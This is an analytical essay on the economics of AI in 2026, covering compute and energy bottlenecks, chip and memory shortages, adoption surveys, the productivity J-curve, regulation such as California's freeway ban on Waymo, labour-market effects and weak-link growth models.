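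Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that computing power costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year. He says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At those rates, the one-kilowatt copy costs $1.14 to $1.71 an hour and brings in up to $5.70. Electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for only ten cents of the hourly cost. The price of electricity therefore matters much less to an AI company than whether a site has electricity at all.

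If a copy could do work that now earns a person $40 an hour, many customers would pay far more than $1.71 for it. When computing power is scarce, its price depends on what the highest bidders will pay, so AI labour can stay expensive even when it is cheap to provide. About a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Dylan Patel expects their share to rise. Both companies use some of their computing power for research, which leaves less for customers.

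### The supply chain

The International Energy Agency presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists six bottlenecks for data centres: advanced packaging, memory, grid connections, new transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines. Chip fabrication comes before all of these.

A fabrication plant builds circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps over about three months. A new plant takes several years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports that bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing had tightened over the previous year.

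**Packaging.** An AI processor has to exchange data with its memory extremely quickly, so manufacturers mount the two side by side on a shared base, a process called advanced packaging. Building a new packaging line usually takes a year or two, less than a fabrication plant, but until there are enough lines, finished processors are delayed.

The memory shortage is the easiest to measure because it also affects phones and laptops. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) covers the December forecast from IDC, a market research firm. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND, its long-term storage. IDC expects the average phone price to reach $682 in 2027, about 50% above the 2025 price implied by its growth rates. It expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from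 533 million to about 180 million over the same two years.

The outlook for memory has worsened during 2026. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to fall by 12.9% that year and then grow by 1.9% in 2027. By December it expected them to fall by 14% in 2026 and a further 12.6% in 2027, with no relief until the second half of 2028. High-end memory has a lead time of one to two years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the April report, so orders placed now can add little to supply in 2027.

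**Grid connection.** A developer can get a data centre running in two to three years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight in advanced economies, according to the IEA's earlier report *Energy and AI* (2025). The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in connection queues worldwide. Many of those are wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which would add to supply. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. For example, a data centre could connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when supply is short.

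In November the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, as Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. At full load all year, these sites would use about 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole grid now supplies at its peak, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Developers seem unlikely to build all of them on time.

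**Power equipment.** Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take two to three years to arrive after they are ordered, and gas turbines take five. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Some developers plan to generate their own power instead of using the grid, but without the grid as backup they have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. They also face the same wait for turbines. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, and *The IEA Weighs in* puts the amount under construction at 5.6 gigawatts.

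Morales concludes from the IEA's report that grids, not chips, are the bottleneck. That may be true in Virginia or Dublin, but a company can ship chips to a place with spare power, whereas a memory shortage affects data centres everywhere. Developers have made little use of this option so far. Kauf counts 21 large AI sites now going up in the United States, and all but two of them lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more people.

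Part of the shortage is deliberate. In June, IDC (2026) wrote that the big memory makers were putting profitability ahead of volume. Turbine and transformer makers are also wary of building many new factories, because a factory takes years to pay for itself and the orders depend on AI investment that could collapse. The largest technology companies were on course to spend about $700 billion in 2026, and the IEA says data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets. If investors lost confidence, the shortages and much of the construction might end quickly.

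### More work from each chip

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November, the IEA projected that they would use roughly 1,000 by 2030 if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is growth of about 16% a year. The IEA's April projection was 950, so the shortages have not led it to lower its forecast, though they have made it more sceptical of much faster growth before 2030.

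Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a method needs to reach a given result, has improved far faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it improves about sixfold a year. That estimate concerns training, but a model that needs less computation to train is usually cheaper to run as well. The IEA has a more direct figure for running models, though both figures are imprecise. It reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, thanks to better chips as well as better software.

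With 16% more electricity and six times as much work from each unit of it, data centres could do about seven times as much work after a year (1.16 × 6 ≈ 7), if the tasks stayed the same. A sixfold annual gain doubles the work each chip can do in less than five months, so on these figures, halving the supply of chips would set AI back by the same amount of time. This is probably the best argument that physical shortages won't hold AI back for long.

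But the tasks are changing too, and the IEA says that video generation, reasoning and work by agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. If an agent's task takes 1,000 times as much, switching just 0.6% of requests from simple questions to such tasks would cancel the whole sevenfold gain, even if the total number of requests stayed the same. At 300 times as much, 2% would be enough. The number of requests is also growing, since the major AI companies reported three times as many active users in April as a year earlier.

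Lower prices also increase demand. If the price of a task fell to a sixth and customers wanted ten times as many, a sevenfold increase in supply would not meet demand. The price would have to stay high enough that some customers went without. A household might stop using an agent to compare holiday prices while a bank kept hundreds of agents running, because the bank earns more from each.

Efficiency gains lower the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability. An employer satisfied with last year's model can run it for far less this year, but one who needs the newest model may pay as much as before. Shortages therefore matter most for work that AI has only just become able to do, which includes most of the difficult jobs people expect it to take over next.

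### Machines that build more machines

In the longer run, AI might remove the physical limits. It could design better chips fairly soon, since existing plants can often make new designs. For the supply of chips and electricity to grow much faster than it does today, robots would have to build the plants, the power stations and more robots. Today's industry can't grow this way because doubling the number of factories doesn't double the number of workers.

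Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to start by directing human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. With today's physical technology and all mental work automated, they estimate that robots and factories could build enough to double their number in about a year. China's economy took about seven years to double when it was growing at 10% a year. They think that microscopic machines, which nobody has built yet, might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

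A simple model shows which assumptions matter. If the industrial base grows at a steady rate g, then

g = s × a × e^(−gT) − δ

Here a is the value of new equipment that each dollar of existing equipment can make in a year, and s is the share of this output that goes to expanding the base. T is the number of years between starting to build something and switching it on, and δ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year. The term e^(−gT) appears because the plants that open today were started T years ago, when the base was smaller.

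Suppose each dollar of equipment makes a dollar's worth of new equipment a year, and 10% wears out. The base then doubles in:

| Construction time | All output goes to expansion | Half goes to expansion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |

Even the slowest of these growth rates would be faster than any large economy has ever grown, so the change would be enormous even if Hadshar and Davidson were wrong by a factor of four. But doubling every year requires very short construction times, or factories that make much more than their own value each year. A five-year wait for turbines would rule out annual doubling unless robots could also build turbine factories quickly or use another source of power.

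The IEA found through satellite tracking that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in under a year. This is evidence that construction can move quickly when there is enough money. However, the growth relied on parts that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. AI already takes about half of the world's memory capacity, so doubling its share would use all of it. After that, AI's memory supply could grow only as fast as the memory industry.

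To double in size, an industrial base that builds everything for itself would have to double its copper, its transformers and the machines that print circuits on chips, and the slowest of these to grow would hold back the rest. New mines are a particular difficulty. The IEA's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) found that they had taken more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Much of that time goes on exploration, studies and permits, and AI might shorten the first two. Recycling and substitute materials would also help, but they would need their own factories.

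The one-year estimate also assumes that robots can do all the physical work, which is far beyond what they can do now. In the IEA's projections, economic growth from AI raises the world's energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%, partly because the IEA expects most of the growth to be in office-based services. An industrial base that doubled even every five years would need far more energy than that. The IEA's model spreads productivity gains across existing tasks, so its projections don't cover what would happen if robots replaced the workers who build factories.

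Even if robots could build a power station in months, the project would still need a site and permission to build on it. Communities are already opposing data centres because of electricity prices and environmental damage, and capacity that doubled every year would constantly need new sites.

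## How firms, laws and public institutions set the pace of adoption

Chips and electricity affect how much AI work is for sale and at what price. How much of it a firm uses, and what changes as a result, depends largely on the firm and the laws it works under.

Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle claims for water damage. A trial is easy, because a few claims handlers can paste letters into a chatbot and compare its decisions with their own. To handle real claims, the AI needs the policy, the photographs and the customer's payment history. These may sit in three separate systems, one of them twenty years old, and the security team has to approve access. The insurer then has to redesign the work, because if every claim still passes across six desks, a faster answer at one of them saves only a few minutes. To save days, the insurer would have to let the AI pay small claims immediately and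 send only the disputed ones to people.

Automating simple insurance claims changes the jobs that remain. A handler who used to close forty simple claims a day may now spend the day on eight angry customers. This takes different training, and a manager who still counts closed claims will wrongly conclude that the handler is working less hard. If an outside company answers the phones under a contract with two years left, the insurer may have to keep paying for calls that no longer come in. A trial of the automation might take a month, but the other changes need the agreement of security staff, lawyers, suppliers and sometimes a union.

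Most organisations seem to be early in this process. In August 2026, 49% of American employees in Gallup's running survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In May, 65% of employees in organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

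### What took factories forty years

Electricity is the usual example of how long the later steps can take. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through a long shaft and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed, as History News Network describes. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, which draws on a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David.

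The main reason was that the old factories still worked. A firm should scrap a working plant only if the full cost of a new one, including building it, is lower than the cost of running the old one. Suppose an old steam plant costs $100 to run for each unit of output, and an electric one costs $80 plus $30 for the building and machines. The owner keeps the old plant, because $100 is less than $110. An owner who has to build anyway chooses electricity, because a new steam plant would cost $130 ($100 plus $30). So owners adopt the better technology only when their old buildings wear out or demand outgrows them.

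In the meantime, many owners added motors to the equipment they had, as David and Wright (1999) describe in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. In this "group drive", one motor turned a section of shafting that drove several machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to line up along a shaft, so firms could build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. The buildings could be lighter because they didn't have to support heavy shafts, and a repair in one department didn't stop the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers these gains in output more important than the energy that motors saved.

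Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, but grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in nearly every major industry.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Utilities had cut their prices sharply after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration raised the real hourly wages of industrial workers by 50% to 70%, which gave firms a strong reason to save labour. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of the two developments. One case with so many favourable conditions can't establish that a new technology always takes forty years, but it does explain how a technology can be widely available and in use for a long time before it makes much difference. An insurer that gives its claims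 handlers a chatbot but still passes claims across six desks is like a factory using group drive, because it has adopted the new technology without reorganising the work around it.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work costs money, and official statistics understate a firm's productivity during the redesign, then overstate the improvement afterward. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and ten of them spend a year working out new procedures for using AI. Sales fall by 10% while the number of employees stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The new procedures are valuable, but national accounts rarely count them as output. The next year, all 100 employees do their ordinary work, and the procedures raise output to 15% above its original level. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90% to 115% of its original level, which overstates the improvement because part of the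 rise is the return on the previous year's work.

Plotted over time, measured productivity dips below its true level and later rises above it, roughly like a letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, model this for technologies with many uses, including AI. If a firm's other inputs hold steady, a simplified version of the accounting is:

measured growth − true growth ≈ k × g(K) − i × g(I)

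Here I is yearly spending on intangible assets such as new procedures and skills, and i is its share of output. K is the stock of those assets, and k is the share of income it earns. g(I) and g(K) are the growth rates of I and K. Early on, firms have few such assets and are quickly increasing their spending on them. If i is 2% and g(I) is 30%, while k is 0.5% and g(K) is 20%, measured growth is 0.5 percentage points too low. Later, the spending levels off and the assets keep producing. If i is 4% and g(I) is 2%, while k is 6% and g(K) is 8%, measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too high.

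Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that making this adjustment for computer hardware and software puts American productivity 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017. In the 2018 version of their paper, they found that AI-related investment had small but growing effects.

The J-curve can explain disappointing productivity figures, but a useless technology would produce them too. The J-curve explanation depends on firms actually investing in new ways of working. Only about a quarter of employees have heard of a clear plan, so many firms probably haven't begun. At those firms, the gain isn't missing from the statistics, because it hasn't happened yet.

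### Any use and intensive use

Surveys of AI adoption give very different results. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) cites American figures of 18%, 41% and 78% from the end of 2025. The first is the share of firms that use AI, so a ten-person landscaping company counts as much as a bank with 40,000 staff. The second is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs. The third also comes from a survey of firms, but it weights each firm by headcount, so if one executive at the bank reports some use of AI, all 40,000 employees are counted.

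The official data on firms' AI use come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the reported share and makes earlier figures a poor comparison. With the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2029.

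The bureau then changed the question again, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence" and reminds them of the old name. The share of firms that say they do has barely changed, at 25.0% in the survey ending 1 November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of firms unsure whether they use it rose to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name is the reason.

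Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates an average adoption rate of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives a higher figure for firms overall, 55.9% for September, based on an index of payments made through Ramp, a company that handles business spending. But Ramp's customers aren't a representative sample, and a firm can pay for AI that few of its employees use.

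For workers, the most useful survey asks about time as well as use. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports the results for May. Set beside the others, they show how quickly the numbers shrink as the definition gets stricter:

| Measure, United States | Date in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September | 55.9% | Benaich |
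| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | May | 45.2% | Nordqvist |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a week | August | 32% | Gallup |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | to 1 November | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| Employees who use AI daily | August | 16% | Gallup |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | May | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
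| Working hours saved | May | 2.2% | Nordqvist |

The last two rows allow a rough calculation. If 6.3 hours with AI replaced 8.5 hours without it, AI made that work about 1.35 times as fast. The same gain across all work would save about a quarter of everyone's time. The actual saving would be lower because people choose the tasks where AI helps them most, and the time savings are survey estimates. Still, the total saving seems to be small more because people use AI for little of their work than because it helps little when they use it.

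Use is also shallow within the firms that have adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. It found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and seldom in production or distribution. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks and not to replace any. About one firm in ten responded, so the figures could be off if keen AI users were more likely to answer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

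Intensive use of AI may now be growing much faster than first use. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of American adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. These figures include use at home, and two polls show only a short trend, but a survey of whether firms use AI at all would miss this kind of change.

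### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give the best-known argument that AI will change the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect a large effect. They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, which move at different speeds. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates these stages with legal research. A new language model is an invention, a research tool for lawyers built on the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Benchmarks measure the first stage and provide little information about the third.

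Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed about two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came when doctors already suspected sepsis.

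The more harm an error does, the more reliable an AI system must be and the longer it takes to prove that it is. Suppose AI saves a hospital $40 on each scan it reads, and a missed tumour costs $200,000 in harm and compensation. One extra missed tumour in 5,000 scans would cancel the saving. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the hospital would need about 15,000 scans without such an error, and it would have to wait to find out which patients developed cancer. A shop that uses AI to write adverts can accept one bad advert in ten and learn from each within days.

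Their position has hardly changed since the essay, but they have clarified what would fall outside it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, warned that readers who had accepted the thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it, since it doesn't depend on any one model being weak. Later that year, they and several of the researchers behind the AI 2027 forecast published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do everything people can, and that such an AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks.

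The AI-written proofs of 2026 don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, and most of the adoption figures fit it well. The figures fit the opposing view almost as well, since Kokotajlo doesn't expect AI to transform ordinary firms before it has automated AI research. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a better test. If it rose from 6% to 50% within two or three years, or if hospitals began to let AI treat patients without a doctor, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about the limits on speed that matter most to their argument.

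### Why AI might spread faster than motors did

Critics have replied at length to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, including Scott Alexander in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the view. A more useful reply concerns what adoption requires.

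AI needs little new equipment at the firm that uses it. The insurer already has computers and an internet connection, so nothing like the old steam plant has to wear out first. Consistent with this, AI has spread faster than electric motors did. Nearly twenty years after the first generating stations, motors supplied under 5% of factory power. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, people used generative AI in 6.3% of working hours. AI doesn't do all the work in those hours, so the comparison overstates its lead somewhat, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the result. The insurer's procedures, contracts and employees' habits can still slow adoption, because unlike a steam plant they don't wear out on a schedule.

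AI can also help with its own introduction, which motors could not. An agent could study the twenty-year-old claims system, write a program to connect it to the others, document how handlers decide difficult cases and prepare the training. If it can operate an ordinary screen as a person does, it may not need the connection. This could shorten the technical steps from months to days. But the agent would still need permission to see customers' bank details, and a supplier would still have no reason to give up a profitable contract.

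If established firms are too slow, new ones may replace them. A new insurer can design its work around AI from the start because it has no existing processes to replace. Yotzov and colleagues find more use of AI at younger firms. But replacement takes time even when the newcomers are much better. If they start with 1% of a market and their sales double every year relative to everyone else's, they reach half of it in a little under seven years. With relative growth of 50% a year, which would still be remarkable, it takes about eleven. The threat of replacement may bring change sooner, because an established insurer that sees customers leaving has a reason to renegotiate its contracts now.

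This reply is fairly convincing for software, marketing and other work where a new firm needs only customers, but a new hospital, bank or airline also needs a licence.

### Permission, liability and required decisions

Laws slow adoption in several ways, and better AI helps with some of them more than others.

Licensing restricts who may do certain jobs. A lawyer, doctor or electrician has to pass exams and register, and an AI system generally can't get a license. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. A licensed person can often use AI and sign the result, so licensing tends to turn full automation into supervised automation. The number of licensed people then limits output, just as the number of reviewers limits it in software. Only a legislature or a licensing board can lift this limit, and many boards consist of members of the profession.

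Products such as medicines, aircraft and many medical devices need approval before sale. The maker has to show a regulator that the product is safe and works, and for medicines this includes trials that last years. Approval suits software in one way, because every copy can be sold once the first has passed. But AI improves so quickly that if review takes a year, hospitals may receive a version several generations old, and a large change can require a new review. The American regulator now lets makers of AI-based devices describe certain changes in advance, which reduces the problem for planned updates.

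Liability law determines who pays after harm occurs. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved families, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and companies kept using chatbots. For surgery or bridge design the sums are far larger, and a firm that can't estimate them may wait until another firm has been sued before adopting AI. But once AI is clearly safer than a person, a hospital may be liable for refusing to use it.

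Some laws require a person to make certain decisions. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the final decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. As with code approval, higher accuracy doesn't remove these requirements. How much they slow the process depends on whether the person studies each case or approves hundreds an hour.

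### Waymo and the freeway

Driverless cars face several of these constraints at once. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, and the company opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. California requires one permit to run driverless cars on public roads and another to charge passengers. American law handles vehicle safety defects through recalls, in which the maker has to fix every affected vehicle.

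Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A gap that size is hard to explain by the choice of comparison alone, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few to compare reliably.

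On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and one had no fix yet.

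A ban may be reasonable even though Waymo's cars crash much less than people do. Most of the miles behind that comparison come from slower streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. An average over millions of ordinary miles is also weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed road. And unlike human drivers, the cars share software, so when several of them drive into a closure, every car in the fleet might do the same. Shared software also makes repair faster, since a correct update fixes every car, which no amount of training could do for human drivers.

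If the cars are also safer on freeways, the ban will lead to some injuries that they would have prevented, because passengers now ride there with human drivers. Nobody will be able to identify those passengers, but a regulator who allowed a freeway disaster would have to explain it. This gives regulators a reason to react faster to incidents than to good average results. Seventeen years after the project began, Waymo's record totals 270 million miles, about what Americans drive in 45 minutes.

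### Schools

Public institutions can also decide for many people at once. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

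The districts had little firm evidence. Education Week reported in November, in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, that a Stanford review had found 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. It takes six years to find out whether a child who used AI at nine writes better at fifteen, far longer than a school term or an AI training run. Waiting is defensible when results take that long, but a district that bans AI everywhere can't compare classrooms that use it with classrooms that don't.

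This kind of ban is much harder to enforce than the one on Waymo, because police can see a driverless car on a freeway but teachers can't see what a student does with a phone at home. Student use may therefore keep growing while use by teachers and schools, which would be easier to study and improve, stops.

### Jobs where AI has got furthest

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. If AI were already replacing many workers, the effect should show up first at the firms that have adopted it most. Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to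 report cutting jobs. This is a correlation across firms, but it suggests that the overall figures could change as more firms expand beyond their first few uses of AI.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI on average to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Firms have been good at predicting whether they will use AI within six months. Adoption in mid-2025 matched the plans they had reported in January (Federal Reserve, 2026). Predicting the effects three years ahead is much harder, and the executives made their forecasts before most of the advances of 2026.

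Call centres are among the most exposed workplaces, since a chatbot can take over whole conversations. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

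Yet in the Philippines, one of the industry's centres, the trade association says that contact centres and similar business-service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is growth of around 3% in an industry of some 1.8 million people. Both findings can be true. The Philippine figure stops at the end of 2025 and includes work such as accounting. Firms under pressure to cut costs may also be moving jobs there from richer countries while introducing chatbots. In any case, a fall of 5.3% in almost three years is slow for an occupation that many people expected AI to eliminate.

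The evidence on young programmers is more worrying and harder to interpret. Using payroll records covering millions of American workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. In the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, even after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm.

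The timing makes it doubtful that AI alone explains the decline, which started around the end of 2022, when models could do little real programming. Interest rates were also rising, technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a tax change had made software salaries more expensive for American firms. Controlling for firm-wide changes accounts for some of these effects, but not for the possibility that a firm reacts to higher costs by cutting junior programmers in particular.

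Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) used a different source, the government's monthly household survey. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, where programmers ranked first. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. The study found no such fall for older workers.

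In both studies, the effect, if AI is causing it, comes through hiring. That would also explain why so few firms report cutting jobs because of AI, since a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of it as a cut. A software company that lets AI do beginners' work saves their salaries immediately. It notices the lack of engineers it has trained itself only when it needs people with eight years' experience, and by then its competitors may have stopped training beginners too.

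## What partial automation does to economic growth

Suppose a company renovates kitchens. Its ten designers and ten fitters all earn the same, and they finish ten kitchens a month. Then AI learns to design kitchens instantly and for free. The company still finishes only ten a month, because the same ten fitters have to install each one. More careful designs may save the fitters some work, for instance if every cabinet fits on the first try. The designers could also retrain as fitters, and if they became equally good at it, the company would finish twenty kitchens a month.

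When an economy automates some of its tasks, how much richer it gets depends on how well the automated tasks can substitute for those that remain expensive, and on what happens to the people whose work was automated.

### The weak-link model

Economists call essential tasks that hold back the rest, such as fitting, weak links. For two tasks, the usual production function is

Y = (a × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

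Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, a is the weight of the first, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as the task becomes more plentiful. If the supply of one task grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches a finite limit determined by the other task.

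At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1 and the arithmetic is easy. If every quantity starts at 1, the weights equal the tasks' shares of total cost, which are half each for the kitchen company:

1/Y = 0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂

Doubling the amount of design raises output by a third, increasing it tenfold raises output by 82%, and an unlimited amount doubles output. These figures follow Amdahl's law, with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

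The general formula follows in one step. Let s be the cost share of the tasks that become unlimited. Their term disappears and leaves 1 − s, so output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, meaning work someone could do remotely at a computer. The table shows how much GDP would rise if machines did all this work with infinite productivity. The last column shows the rise if all the people and resources this frees also moved to the remaining tasks.

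| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive tasks (a third of GDP) | Cognitive tasks, with people and machines moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by 19% (their paper prints 18%), which is less than a decade of ordinary growth at 2% a year.

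But their formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it assumes that resources freed by automation, such as the kitchen designers, aren't used elsewhere. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks, the output of those tasks would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the exponent in the formula would rise from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). Benjamin Jones's figure for research, 2.25 times for the same share and the same σ of 0.5, matches this version. The actual gain is probably between the two, since few tax lawyers can quickly become electricians and office towers don't work well as hospitals. If the office workers moved and did their new work well, but buildings and machines stayed in their old uses, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%.

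### Baumol's cost disease

When a task gets cheaper, it becomes a smaller part of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, a tenfold increase in design cuts design's share of the cost of a kitchen from 50% to 9%, so further improvements in design hardly matter.

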